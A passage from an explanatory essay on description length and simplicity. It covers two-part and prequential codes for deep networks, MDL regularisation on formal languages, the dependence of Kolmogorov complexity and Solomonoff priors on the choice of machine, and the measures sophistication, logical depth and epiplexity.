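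A coin with two parameters shows how much this matters. Let its chance of heads be (1 + ab)/2, with a and b anywhere between −1 and 1. Counting parameters gives a description length of log2 1,000, or about 10 bits, for the parameters after 1,000 tosses. The coin is fair whenever a or b is zero. If half the tosses are heads, they determine the chance of heads to within about 0.016, and 14% of all pairs (a, b) give a chance that close to 1/2. Identifying that region takes only 2.8 bits. The same calculation for a coin with one parameter, (1 + c)/2, gives 5.0 bits, so the extra parameter makes the description shorter. With 70% heads, the two-parameter coin takes 5.2 bits. The number of bits needed to describe a family's parameters can therefore depend on the data as well as on the number of parameters.

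The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory to deal with families of this kind. The theory replaces k/2 with the learning coefficient λ, so the number of bits needed for the parameters grows as λ log2 n. In ordinary families λ equals k/2. For the two-parameter coin it is 1/2 instead of 1, and if the coin is fair, a smaller term reduces the number of bits further.

*Simple versus Short*, an essay on this theory, argues that λ does not measure program length either. It considers programs whose symbols a computer may occasionally misread. If a program still gives the right output after a symbol is misread, that symbol contributes less to λ than one that must be read correctly. Two programs of the same length that fit the data equally well can therefore have different values of λ. The essay concerns Bayesian statistics and notes that the connection to how networks are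 trained is not understood.

### One set of labels, several codes

Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, compared how many bits several codes need to send the same labels when the model is a deep network. The receiver already has the images and needs the label for each, which is one of ten classes. MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 of animals and vehicles. Without a model, the labels take 199 kilobits for MNIST and 166 kilobits for CIFAR-10.

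Three of the codes specify the weights of a trained network. The simplest uses 32 bits for each weight, another uses a network compressed for storage, and the third restricts training to a small random subspace, so MNIST needs only 290 numbers. A variational code specifies each weight as a range of plausible values, and a wider range takes fewer bits. In the prequential code, the receiver trains the network on the labels received so far and uses it to decode the next batch.

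| Code | MNIST, kilobits | Test accuracy | CIFAR-10, kilobits | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
| 32 bits per weight | over 8,600 | 98.4% | over 428,000 | 92.9% |
| Compressed network | over 400 | 98.4% | over 14,000 | 93.3% |
| Random subspace | over 9.28 | 90% | over 92.8 | 70% |
| Variational | 22.2 | 98.2% | 89.0 | 66.5% |
| Prequential | 4.10 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |

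The rows use different networks, and the "over" figures count only the weights, so this is not a controlled comparison of codes. Still, on CIFAR-10, two networks with test accuracy near 93% take over 428,000 kilobits under one code and 45.3 kilobits under another. Judged by the first length, a deep network is a far worse account of the labels than a plain list, but judged by the second, it is a much better one.

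For an ordinary model family with enough data, the two-part and prequential description lengths would differ by only a constant. Blier and Ollivier point out that the proof requires, among other conditions, that each parameter setting give a different distribution and that the data come from the family. Deep networks usually meet none of these conditions.

The prequential total is also short because the sender and receiver already share the architecture, training algorithm and random seed, and the total omits the bits for the training program. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) makes this dependence part of the definition by treating prequential length as the information in a dataset relative to a learning algorithm. In Blier and Ollivier's experiments, adding distorted copies of the images and a step that rescales activations changed the length for the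 same basic architecture. The running total for the best CIFAR-10 network fell below that of the plain list only after 5,000 images, although new labels already took fewer bits than in the list after 1,000.

Real compression of the labels is evidence that they have structure, whatever the training algorithm. Networks can memorise random labels, but when Blier and Ollivier trained one on such labels with the variational method, the code ended up as long as a plain list of the labels, and the weights held no information.

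### Does the regret measure the network?

A receiver who decodes all the labels prequentially can reproduce the final network, even though the message doesn't include its weights. The message therefore seems to contain a description of the network. One estimate of that description's length is the prequential total minus the number of bits the same labels take under the final network. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses this estimate but calls it "not rigorous". *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of it and calls the difference the prequential regret.

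Write X for the training inputs, Y for their labels and θ for the trained weights. The theorem states that

average regret ≥ H(θ | X) − H(θ | X, Y),

where H is the average code length of θ for someone who knows what stands after the bar. If training is deterministic, X and Y determine θ and the last term is zero. The average regret is then at least the average code length of the weights. The code in question comes from the training algorithm itself. Imagine keeping the images, drawing their labels again from the source, retraining, and recording how often each setting of the weights results. Common settings get short codewords.

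The proof requires the final network to give the training labels at least as high a probability as their conditional probability given only X and θ. Replacing the network's probability with this conditional probability can then only lower the regret. Bayes' rule converts the probability of the labels given the weights into the probability of the weights given the labels, which produces the two H terms. The remaining term is the extra length of the prequential code compared with a code based on the labels' true distribution, which cannot be negative on average.

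Yang and colleagues say the condition fails if the network fits poorly or if the weights nearly identify the labels. They cannot check it directly for real networks, and they assume throughout that the regret is not negative. In the extreme case where every image has exactly one possible label, the condition requires the network to give the training labels a probability of exactly 1. Drawing the labels again then changes nothing, so the weights convey no information about the labels and the right-hand side of the theorem is zero. The theorem therefore does not bound the length of the weights in a code that ignores the training algorithm, such as 32 bits per weight.

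They then derive a limit on how many of n test examples a deterministically trained network can get wrong after training on m others. The derivation has to encode which of the m + n examples were used for training. The limit excludes only outcomes less likely than a threshold, which is always below the probability of any single split into training and test examples. Getting all n test examples wrong is at least as likely as a single split, so the limit never falls below n and excludes no possible number of errors.

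The experiments give better support for a link with generalisation. Yang and colleagues trained 540 networks on subsets of CIFAR-10. Among those with training accuracy above 85%, the regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between training and test performance, against 0.25 or less for an existing estimate of the information in the weights. Part of this correlation is expected, because the regret and the performance gap both subtract training loss from something close to test loss. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* observes that prequential coding scores the network on each batch before training on it, so the losses are effectively estimates of test loss. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, three of 99 networks had negative regret, which breaks the assumption. All three had failed to fit the training data.

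### Whether the shortest network has the right rule

Unlike image labels, a formal language (a set of strings defined by exact rules) provides an agreed correct rule to compare a network with. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, used six such languages. For each, they had a network that predicts the next symbol with exactly the right probabilities, either built by hand or found in an earlier search. They started the search from this correct network, so they tested whether optimizing a score would preserve the right rule, not whether it would find the rule from scratch.

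The MDL score adds the bits needed to describe the network to the bits needed to encode the training strings. The usual alternatives penalise the size of the weights by adding up their absolute values (L1) or their squares (L2). A small weight can still take many digits to write down, so these penalties do not limit how much information the network stores. The search used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps those with good scores. The percentages below show how far the selected network's code length on test strings was from the best possible.

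| Language | Correct network, bits | MDL network, bits | MDL | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some a's, then as many b's | 139 | 139 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 13.0% |
| Equal runs of a's, b's and c's | 241 | 241 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Matched parentheses | 113 | 113 | 0.1% | 7.5% | 10.7% | 15.1% |
| Matched parentheses and brackets | 579 | 327 | 2.0% | 16.1% | 21.3% | 12.5% |
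| Nested additions | 967 | 431 | −0.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 7.0% |
| Fragment of English | 870 | 414 | 2.0% | 12.6% | 21.0% | 39.4% |

MDL did best on every language, and on the first three it kept a network of the same length as the correct one with almost identical predictions. On parentheses and brackets, it replaced the correct network with a shorter one that made worse predictions. The replacement needed 9 more bits to encode the training strings but 252 fewer to describe the network itself, so it scored better. At the 2% loss seen on the test strings, a training sample about six times as large would have been enough to give the correct network the better score. The replacement for the English fragment gave probability zero to a symbol that the grammar allows. A single training sentence with that symbol in that position would have ruled out this replacement. In both cases a shorter correct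 network may exist, since hand-built networks can be larger than necessary, but the search did not return one.

Some of MDL's advantage over L1 and L2 came from letting the networks grow. When Abudy and colleagues fixed the architecture and changed only the weights, L1 and L2 stayed within 0.2% of the optimum on the first two languages and within 1.2% on matched parentheses. MDL was as close or slightly closer on those tasks.

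Nur Lan and colleagues had reported a related result for LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network, in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024). On strings of a's followed by equally many b's, the correct network was a minimum of the MDL score but not of the scores with L1 or L2 penalties. Their earlier search with MDL had found networks that handled several languages perfectly, though it failed on matched parentheses and brackets. Description length jumps as the weights change, so gradient descent cannot minimise it directly, which makes the shortest network difficult to find. Abudy and colleagues could therefore use gradient descent to test only the other penalties, which moved the networks away from the correct solutions.

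The MDL score depends on how they chose to encode a network. They write each weight as a fraction, so 1/10 has a short code and 0.02234, which is 1117/50,000, has a long one. They chose this code because it matches an intuitive idea of simplicity, whereas 1/10 would not be simple in ordinary binary notation. They also let the search use any special function that the correct network needed for its language. With only ordinary units, a network would need several of them to build that function, which would take more bits and could make an approximation the shorter description.

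## Kolmogorov complexity and the choice of programming language

MDL can only compare the families of models that somebody has listed, so it misses any pattern that none of them captures. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently found a measure that needs no such list, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the data. On this view, that program is the best explanation of the data. The measure covers every computable pattern, because a program can express any of them, but somebody still has to choose the programming language.

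### The shortest program

Suppose a computer U runs programs written as strings of bits, and no program is the beginning of another. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length of the shortest program p that makes U output x:

K_U(x) = min{|p| : U(p) = x}.

A million zeros have low complexity because the program needs only a loop and the number 1,000,000, which takes about 20 bits to write. A million fair coin tosses almost certainly have no program much shorter than a list of the results, by the same counting argument that applied to the ravens. A program can also consist of a rule followed by its exceptions, so a two-part description is one way of writing a program. K gives only the total length, and separating the rule from the exceptions requires another measure, called sophistication.

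Solomonoff wanted to predict how a string would continue. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to the field, gives his formula for the prior probability of x:

M(x) = Σ 2^−|p|, summed over the programs whose output begins with x.

The algorithmic probability of x is the probability that the output of a universal machine U begins with x when coin tosses supply the program. Every program that produces such output counts, but each extra bit of length halves its weight.

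No algorithm can calculate K for every string. If one existed, a program could use it to search through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity is above a million bits. That program would contain only the algorithm, a loop and the number 1,000,000, so it would be much shorter than a million bits, yet it would output a string that has no program that short. If the algorithm itself is very long, a larger number gives the same contradiction. The length of any program that outputs x is still an upper limit on K. But shorter programs may still be running, and no general method can tell whether they will ever output x. K therefore fails even the weakest test of objectivity, which requires that everyone who adopts the code can work out the same total.

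### The invariance theorem

The main argument for ignoring the choice of language is a theorem about interpreters. A computer U is universal if, for every computer V, there is a string i such that U(ip) = V(p) for every program p. The string i is an interpreter for V, written in the language of U. The invariance theorem states that for any universal U and any V there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

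K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c.

To prove it, let p be the shortest program that outputs x on V. Then the program ip outputs x on U and has length |i| + K_V(x). Setting c = |i| gives the inequality, and c does not depend on x because the same interpreter works for every program.

*Law without law* (2017) notes that researchers use this inequality to justify picking an arbitrary universal machine. That is reasonable for results about very long strings. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) points out that if we fix two machines and consider longer and longer stretches of a sequence, the complexities per symbol on the two machines converge. But the difference between the two complexities can be any size if we choose the machines after fixing the sequence.

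Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives the example of a string s produced by a million coin tosses. On an ordinary machine, U_nice, the shortest program for s is almost certainly about a million bits long. A second machine, U_bad, outputs s when given the program 0, and when given a program starting with 1, runs the rest of it on U_nice. U_bad is universal, and every program for U_nice needs only one extra bit to run on it, but s has a complexity of 1 bit on U_bad. The theorem still holds, because an interpreter for U_bad on U_nice has to contain s, which makes c about a million.

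The theorem also allows two machines to rank hypotheses differently. Let c be the length in bits of an interpreter that runs the first machine's programs on the second, and d the length of one that does the reverse. Switching from the first machine to the second can lengthen the leading hypothesis's description by up to c bits and shorten its rival's by up to d. The ranking is certain to stay the same only if the lead is larger than c + d.

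### Grue in bits

In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman devised a problem that shows how such a reversal could affect an ordinary prediction. Suppose someone examines one emerald a day for 1,024 days. Call an emerald "grue" if it is green and examined by day 700, or blue and examined later. Call it "bleen" if it is blue and examined by day 700, or green and examined later. Every emerald examined through day 700 has been green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" predicts a green emerald on day 701, while "all emeralds are grue" predicts a blue one.

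In a language with words for green and blue, the grue hypothesis is "green, then switch to the other colour after day 700". Picking one of 1,024 days takes 10 bits. If the switch operator takes another 3, the grue hypothesis is 13 bits longer than the green one, and Solomonoff's weights favour green by 8,192 to 1. In a language with words for grue and bleen, the green hypothesis becomes "grue, then switch to the other colour after day 700". It is now 13 bits longer than the grue hypothesis, and the weights favour grue by 8,192 to 1. The switch serves as the interpreter in both directions, so c and d are both 13, and the lead moves by 26 bits, the maximum the theorem allows.

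The 700 green emeralds do not correct this. Both hypotheses gave each of them a probability of 1, so encoding them took 0 bits either way and the gap is still 13 bits. A long run of green does count against a change of colour in general. In the green language, the 1,024 possible switch days together start with an eighth of the weight of "always green", and after 512 days without a switch only half of that remains. But the weight of a switch right after day 700 stays at 1/8,192 of the weight of "always green" until day 701.

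Evidence from after the switch date does settle the matter. Suppose the observer records the wrong colour 1% of the time. From day 701, each emerald recorded as green takes 0.01 bits under the green hypothesis and 6.64 under the grue one. Two such emeralds overcome a 13-bit handicap. Overcoming a handicap of a million bits, which a machine like U_bad could impose, would take about 151,000 emeralds.

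In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) calls machines built on such primitives "gruesome" and argues that Solomonoff's theory contains no reason to reject them. An instrument needs a clock to detect grue but not to detect green. That may be a good reason to prefer "green", but it is a fact about instruments that the theory does not include.

### What more data can settle

Defenders of Solomonoff's method reply that the choice of machine matters less as evidence accumulates. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, state that when a sequence follows a computable rule, the number of wrong predictions is at most a multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. Changing the machine therefore changes this limit only by a constant. However, if the sequence's shortest program on some machine is longer than m bits, the result does not guarantee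 fewer than m errors.

This reply assumes that the data needed to tell the hypotheses apart will arrive, but an agent that chooses its own actions may never collect them. Leike and Hutter study AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an agent that uses a universal prior over environments and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. They construct a "dogmatic" prior around an arbitrary rule of behaviour. This prior puts a large weight on an environment that looks like all the others while the agent obeys the rule, but gives zero reward forever once the agent breaks it.

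For example, suppose this environment has 1,000 times the weight of the ordinary mixture of environments, a difference of about 10 bits. If rewards run from 0 to 1, breaking the rule has an expected value of less than 0.001. An agent that expects more than that from obeying will always obey, so it never gets the observation that would refute the threat. Leike and Hutter conclude that no invariance theorem can hold for AIXI, although adding some exploration would help.

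Neth raises a different objection to the reply. Different Solomonoff priors converge with probability 1 as data come in, but nobody can compute any of them. Defenders answer that people can use computable approximations, for instance by ending the search for short programs after a fixed time. Neth argues that these approximations need not converge with one another, so defenders cannot rely on both convergence and computable approximations.

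The argument uses a construction by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Given any computable method of prediction, one can build a sequence by repeatedly adding a bit to which the method gives a probability of at most 1/2. The sequence is computable, but the method never gives its next bit a probability above 1/2. Every computable prior therefore gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and two approximations may exclude different ones. For example, after any number of zeros, a prior that treats every bit as a fair coin toss gives probability 1/2 to another zero, while a prior that puts all its probability on endless zeros gives it probability 1, so the two never agree.

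The approximations could be seen as only tools for estimating an incomputable prior that one really holds, though Neth doubts that any physical agent could hold such a prior. But the dilemma does not affect every choice between hypotheses. If two approximations both give positive weight to green and to grue, examining emeralds after day 700 will still rule out one of the two hypotheses.

Sterkenburg argues that Solomonoff's theory, despite its convergence results, does not justify Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses. If a prior gives a hypothesis weight w, encoding any sequence with the prior's predictions takes at most log2(1/w) bits more than encoding it with the hypothesis's predictions. This holds for any positive w, so the guarantee comes from including every hypothesis, and the proof does not require giving the shortest ones the most weight. Sterkenburg adds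 that the same class of universal priors results if the random programs come from some other suitable distribution instead of fair coin tosses, and then a program's weight no longer reflects its length in the usual way.

### The search for a natural machine

A good argument for one particular machine might remove the arbitrariness, even if data can't. U_bad seems unnatural, and Müller tried to turn that impression into a definition. He proposed that unnatural machines are those that are hard for other machines to emulate. U_nice needs about a million extra bits to emulate U_bad, while U_bad needs only one to emulate U_nice.

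Müller's method feeds random bits to a universal machine. After reading each bit, the machine behaves like some other machine, so the bits produce a random walk from machine to machine. If the walk spent a fixed share of its time at each machine in the long run, these shares would measure how natural the machines were. U_bad would get a tiny share, because the walk would rarely reach it. Using the shares as weights, he could take the probability that a machine outputs a given string when its program is random bits, and average it over all machines. The negative logarithm of that average would be a Kolmogorov complexity that did not depend on any one machine.

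Müller proved that no stable shares exist for the walk. He constructed an infinite series of universal machines, each of which emulates the next with a probability that rises quickly towards 1 along the series. A walk that enters the series therefore has a positive chance of never leaving it. Müller compares the machines to a computer virus, since each mostly emulates slightly modified copies of itself.

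The method does work for some restricted sets of machines, but someone has to choose the set. Müller shows that if one set works, so does the set obtained by renaming all the outputs with a computable one-to-one rule. For example, a rule could leave the first 700 symbols of every output alone and swap 0 and 1 in the rest. With green as 0 and blue as 1, this turns a machine suited to "green" into one suited to "grue". Müller's proofs cover only his own method, but he argues that any other attempt to remove the dependence on a machine would face the same ambiguity, much as the Halpern–Koller theorem rules out useful default conclusions that survive every change of vocabulary.

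### Do ordinary languages agree?

A more practical defence is that nobody uses U_bad. Programmers use languages like Python and C, and an interpreter for one ordinary language written in another is short compared with a large dataset, so the constant would be too small to matter. This is plausible for large datasets, but for a small one, the choice between two existing languages can change which explanation is shorter.

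Suppose a device picks whole numbers at random from a hidden list of nine, and its first three picks are 3, 5 and 8. The list could be 0 to 8 or 1 to 9. Each pick takes 3.17 bits to encode under either hypothesis, so only the length of the program that produces the list can separate them. Python counts from 0, so the first list is `range(9)` and the second is `range(1,10)`. At 8 bits per character, the program for 0 to 8 is 24 bits shorter. APL counts from 1 by default, so the first list is `¯1+⍳9` and the second is `⍳9`, which makes the program for 1 to 9 shorter by 24 bits. Solomonoff's weights for these expressions would give odds of about 17 million to one in favor of 0 to 8 in Python, and the same odds in favor of 1 to 9 in APL. Further picks would change these odds only if one of them was 0 or 9, because both lists contain every number from 1 to 8.

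The lead changes by 48 bits between the two languages. A full APL interpreter written in Python would be far longer than 48 bits, so the invariance theorem allows much larger disagreements. A 48-bit change is enough to reverse the results for the Nixon diamond, where the lead is 1.58 bits, and the 20 coin tosses, where the leads are less than half a bit. It makes no practical difference for the CIFAR-10 labels, where the best code saved about 121,000 bits.

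In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) give up on an absolute measure of simplicity and instead measure how accessible a hypothesis is from a person's "information vantage point", which is everything that person already has, including software and the internet. In their formal version, the machine has access to all this background information, so a program can refer to any known language by its address instead of containing an interpreter. *Hamlet* therefore has a short description for someone who can download it with one command, though someone without that access would have to write out the whole text.

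They prove that, up to a constant that depends on the reference machine, another predictor can outperform Solomonoff's method from this vantage point only to the extent that its code contains extra information about the data. A grue speaker who correctly predicts blue emeralds on day 701 would therefore have to know something about emeralds that the green speaker did not. But on day 700 neither of them can tell who has the extra information. Past success can't settle the question either. Ebtekar and colleagues show by counting that solved problems give no information about the next one unless the learner already has some bias about how problems are related.

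Even with access to every language, which list is simpler in the nine-number example depends on how easy each language is to refer to. If Python and APL are equally easy to refer to, the shortest expressions for both lists are in APL, and the one for 1 to 9 is 24 bits shorter. J, a relative of APL that counts from 0, can write 0 to 8 as `i.9`, so adding it cuts the difference to 8 bits. If J were 9 bits easier to refer to than APL, 0 to 8 would have the shorter description. The vantage point makes the choice of representation explicit and ties it to facts about a particular person, but people with different backgrounds can still get different answers.

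### Small weights and short programs

A neural network might seem a less arbitrary reference machine than a language somebody invented, because researchers already train networks and can measure them. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves a link between the two measures. For a function f from strings to strings that a computer can calculate for every input,

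min ‖θ‖_p^p / δ^p ~ K(f) / log2 K(f).

Here θ is the list of weights of a network that computes f, and ‖θ‖_p^p is the sum of their absolute values, each raised to the power p. With p = 1 or 2 this is the L1 or L2 penalty that Abudy and colleagues compared with MDL. Each weight is a multiple of a fixed step δ. The sign ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows without limit.

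One half of the proof turns a network into a program. Every nonzero weight adds at least δ^p to the sum, so a network with a small sum has few nonzero weights. A program can list them, using about log2 N bits to locate each of N weights and a fixed number of bits per unit of the sum to state their values. The other half turns a program into a network by storing the program's bits in the positions of the nonzero entries of a large, mostly empty table of weights. A small circuit reads the table, and the rest of the network runs the program. The position of each nonzero weight encodes roughly log2 K(f) bits, so the formula divides by that amount.

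The theorem applies to looped transformers. Transformers are the networks behind most current language models, and a looped one applies the same layer repeatedly, here with memory that grows each time. This lets it carry out any computation, which a network with a fixed number of steps and fixed memory cannot do. The fixed step δ is also essential. Ordinary L1 and L2 penalties don't limit stored information because a tiny weight can have many digits, and δ rules out such weights.

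The result concerns very long programs. Musat's method for storing n bits uses about n / (log2 n − 4 log2 log2 n) nonzero weights. For a million bits this is about 375,000, while the limiting formula n / log2 n gives about 50,000. The method only works for programs longer than 65,536 bits, because at that length the denominator is zero. A better method might work for shorter programs, but the theorem gives no guarantee for a hypothesis that takes a few dozen bits.

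The link is also looser than the one between two programming languages. The invariance theorem limits the difference between two lengths to a constant, while Musat's theorem only shows that a ratio approaches 1, so the difference can keep growing. If two functions have complexities of 1,000,000 and 1,000,013 bits, either one could have the smaller minimum norm. Because a constant difference does not affect that ratio's limit, the theorem holds whether K comes from a machine suited to "green" or one suited to "grue", and gives no reason to prefer either. Musat names dependence on the language as the main limitation of Solomonoff's theory.

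The theorem also does not show that training finds the network with the smallest norm. It describes the best possible solution, and the strength of the weight penalty has to match the logarithm of the shortest total description, which nobody can compute in general. Musat also asked whether drawing weights at random would reproduce Solomonoff's prior, and got a partial negative result. If weights are drawn independently from a common distribution, then as networks grow, either small-norm networks become vanishingly rare or almost no network ever outputs anything.

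Networks may still have a measurable preference for certain functions. Sterkenburg discusses experiments by Mingard and colleagues, who drew the weights of feedforward networks at random and found that functions with short descriptions under Lempel–Ziv, a standard compression method, came up more often. He accepts this as a finding about the networks' bias but sees little use in treating Lempel–Ziv as a stand-in for a universal measure of simplicity. He thinks the important question for prediction is which kinds of data suit that bias.

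## Separating structure from noise: sophistication and epiplexity

A million fair coin tosses have close to the highest Kolmogorov complexity possible for a string of that length, although they contain nothing to explain. K counts every bit of the shortest program, whether it belongs to a rule or records an accident. In *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, Vereshchagin and Vitányi contrast coin tosses with a series of observations of the planets. A program for the observations can contain the laws of gravity and the particular values that the laws leave open, while a program for the tosses contains only particular values. Measuring how much there is to explain therefore requires separating the rule from the rest of the program.

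### The structure function

In 1974 Kolmogorov proposed to represent the rule by a finite set S of strings that includes the data x. A two-part description then specifies the set, in K(S) bits, and gives the position of x in a list of its members, in log2|S| bits. Kolmogorov's structure function is the smallest remainder possible when the set may take at most α bits:

h_x(α) = min{log2|S| : x ∈ S, K(S) ≤ α}.

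When α is small, only very simple sets are available, such as the set of all strings as long as x, and the remainder is the full length of x. When α reaches K(x), the set can contain x alone and the remainder is zero. In between, one more bit can specify which half of a set contains x, so the remainder falls by at least one bit for each bit added to α. The two parts together make a program for x, so their total length cannot be less than K(x). These statements ignore terms that grow with the logarithm of the string's length.

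The sophistication of x is the length of the simplest set that brings the total down to K(x), give or take a slack of c bits:

soph_c(x) = min{K(S) : x ∈ S, K(S) + log2|S| ≤ K(x) + c}.

A longer description of the set would only move noise from the remainder into the rule.

Moshe Koppel introduced sophistication in the 1980s, using functions instead of sets. Li and Vitányi, and independently Antunes and Fortnow, later simplified the definition so that the structural part is the shortest program p that outputs x from some input d, provided that p and d together are within c bits of K(x). The program must halt on every input. Otherwise p could be a short interpreter, d could contain everything else, and every string would have the same low sophistication. *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues, 2013) reports that the versions with sets and functions agree up to logarithmic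 terms. *Algorithmic Statistics* (Gács, Tromp and Vitányi) studies the same division between structure and noise.

Suppose the receiver knows that a string is a million bits long, and assume for illustration that a 50-bit program can specify each of the sets below.

| String | Simplest adequate set | Structural part | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | this string alone | 50 bits | 0 bits |
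| Fair coin tosses | every string of this length | 50 bits | 1,000,000 bits |
| 500,000 tosses, each written twice | every string made of equal pairs | 50 bits | 500,000 bits |

For the doubled tosses, the set of all strings is too large because it leaves a remainder of a million bits, twice as many as necessary. A set containing only the doubled string gives the right total, but its description takes 500,000 bits because the rule then includes the outcome of every toss. The set of equal pairs has the shortest description that still gives the right total. The three strings have very different values of K but the same sophistication.

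### Slack and missing examples

The slack c has no natural value, and the result can depend heavily on it. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that any graph obeying the constraints above is approximately the structure function of some string. So for some strings, the total stays slightly above K(x) until the set's description is almost as long as the string. Nearly the whole string then counts as structure if the slack is smaller than that gap, and almost none of it does if the slack is larger.

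Antunes and colleagues show that a very small increase in slack can greatly reduce a string's sophistication. For any large c, there are infinitely many strings whose sophistication falls by at least three quarters of their length when the slack rises from c to c plus a fixed multiple of log c. They conclude that a string's sophistication is a function of the slack and not a single number. The doubled tosses are less sensitive to slack, since the pairing rule stays in their model at any slack below about 500,000 bits.

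Strings with high sophistication exist, but nobody can give an example of one. *Algorithmic statistics* (Vereshchagin and Shen, 2016) explains that random sampling almost never produces them. If a program of k bits describes a random process, the process is a good model of nearly everything it produces, so the structural part needs only about k bits. The strings with the highest sophistication encode answers to the halting problem, the question of which programs eventually stop.

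Gregory Chaitin proved that for any system of axioms there is a limit L such that the system cannot prove that any particular string has complexity above L. High sophistication implies high complexity, so the system also cannot prove that a string has sophistication above L, apart from a constant. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* reports that L is often no more than a few thousand bits on typical machines, while the largest AI models store terabytes. The structure function cannot be computed in general either. *An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence* (2022) describes how an algorithm can only give upper bounds on it that improve over time, as with K.

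### Short programs that are hard to find

A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast test can distinguish from coin tosses. JAX, a machine-learning library, produces random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key. A generator with a 256-bit seed can output a million bits whose complexity is only 256 bits plus the length of the generator. An observer who does not know the seed would have to try up to 2^256 seeds to find this description, so the string looks like a million coin tosses to anyone without the computing power for that search.

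Sophistication does not reflect this difficulty. The set of all the generator's outputs has a short description and 2^256 members, so the string appears to have a simple rule and a remainder of only 256 bits.

Charles Bennett's logical depth, from 1988, takes running time into account. In a simple version, it is the time that the fastest near-shortest program needs:

depth_c(x) = min{time(p) : U(p) = x, |p| ≤ K(x) + c}.

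A string of zeros is shallow because a loop prints it quickly, and a string of coin tosses is shallow because its program just copies it out. Antunes and colleagues give an example of a string with much more elaborate structure, the answers to the halting problem for all programs shorter than n bits. For n = 20 there are 1,048,575 answers, but they can all be worked out from the number of programs that halt, which takes about 20 bits to write down. A computer can run all the programs until that many have stopped, and the rest never will. This takes as long as the slowest program that halts, and that time grows faster than any computable function of n.

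Antunes and colleagues convert depth from a running time into bits by taking the length of the shortest program that halts after running at least that long. Depth measured this way agrees with sophistication up to logarithmic changes in their values and in the slack, so a string of high sophistication takes an extremely long time to compute from its shortest description. *Approximations of Algorithmic and Structural Complexity Validate Cognitive-behavioural Experimental Results* (2015) notes that changing machines can multiply depth by a factor but changes K only by an added constant.

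Depth still does not solve the problem of the pseudorandom string. The generator runs quickly once it has the seed, so its output is shallow. Depth measures how long a short program takes to run, not how hard it is for an observer to find that program.

### Epiplexity

In January 2026 Marc Finzi, Shikai Qiu, Yiding Jiang and colleagues proposed a measure that they call epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity. It applies to a source X of n-bit strings and an observer with a limit of T computing steps. The observer may use any program P that can, within the limit, calculate the probability of a given string and draw samples from the same distribution. The best program, P*, minimises

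|P| + E[log2(1/P(X))],

where E is the average over the source. The epiplexity S_T(X) is the length of P*, and the time-bounded entropy H_T(X) is the average code length of the data under P*. The sum is the two-part MDL total with a time limit on the model.

Adding a time limit to sophistication would not work. Finzi and colleagues show that an interpreter with a built-in timeout always halts, so it would qualify as the structural part of every string and leave everything else to the remainder. Requiring the program to assign probabilities avoids this, because it would have to recognise the generator's outputs to give them a high probability, and a fast program can't.

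They prove that for any observer limited to polynomial time (a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input length), a generator's n-bit output has a time-bounded entropy of nearly n bits and almost no epiplexity. In the proof, if a fast program could encode the outputs in fewer than n − t bits, checking the code length would be a fast test for them. Coin tosses rarely pass this test, by Grünwald's counting argument, and by definition the generator's outputs can't pass it noticeably more often. The model therefore saves almost no bits, and the shortest total description comes from a short program that treats every string as equally likely.

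This result depends on the reference class, the set of objects the string is assumed to be drawn from. The theorem assumes a random seed. If the source is instead one particular output, a program can contain its 256-bit seed and reproduce the string exactly. The seed then counts as structure in the epiplexity, and the time-bounded entropy is zero. The definition limits how long the model runs but doesn't count the computation needed to find it.

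Finzi and colleagues also prove that high epiplexity exists, assuming that some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert. The proof shows only that epiplexity can grow at least in proportion to log n, and does not identify a source. For a million-bit string, log2 n is about 20. The much larger values below come from measurements.

### Estimating it with neural networks

Nobody can search all the programs that run within a time limit, so Finzi and colleagues search neural networks. Their quicker estimate is the prequential regret, roughly the area between the training loss curve and the final loss. A slower method, requential coding, constructs an actual description of a network. A "teacher" network generates synthetic training examples for a "student", and the message specifies those examples. Sender and receiver both have the current student, so each example takes, on average, only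 about as many bits as would be wasted by coding the teacher's samples with the student's predictions instead of the teacher's own. The receiver can then repeat the training and obtain the same student.

The prequential estimate is typically several times larger than the requential one. The two usually rank datasets in a similar order, although nothing guarantees this. Requential coding takes 2 to 10 times as long as prequential coding.

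For each compute budget, the aim is to find the network size and amount of training that give the shortest total description. Training a network with N parameters on D tokens (the units into which data are split) takes about 6ND operations, and applying it to M tokens takes about 2NM. A network with 160 million parameters that trains on 5 billion tokens and then encodes 5 billion more therefore needs about 6.4 × 10^18 operations.

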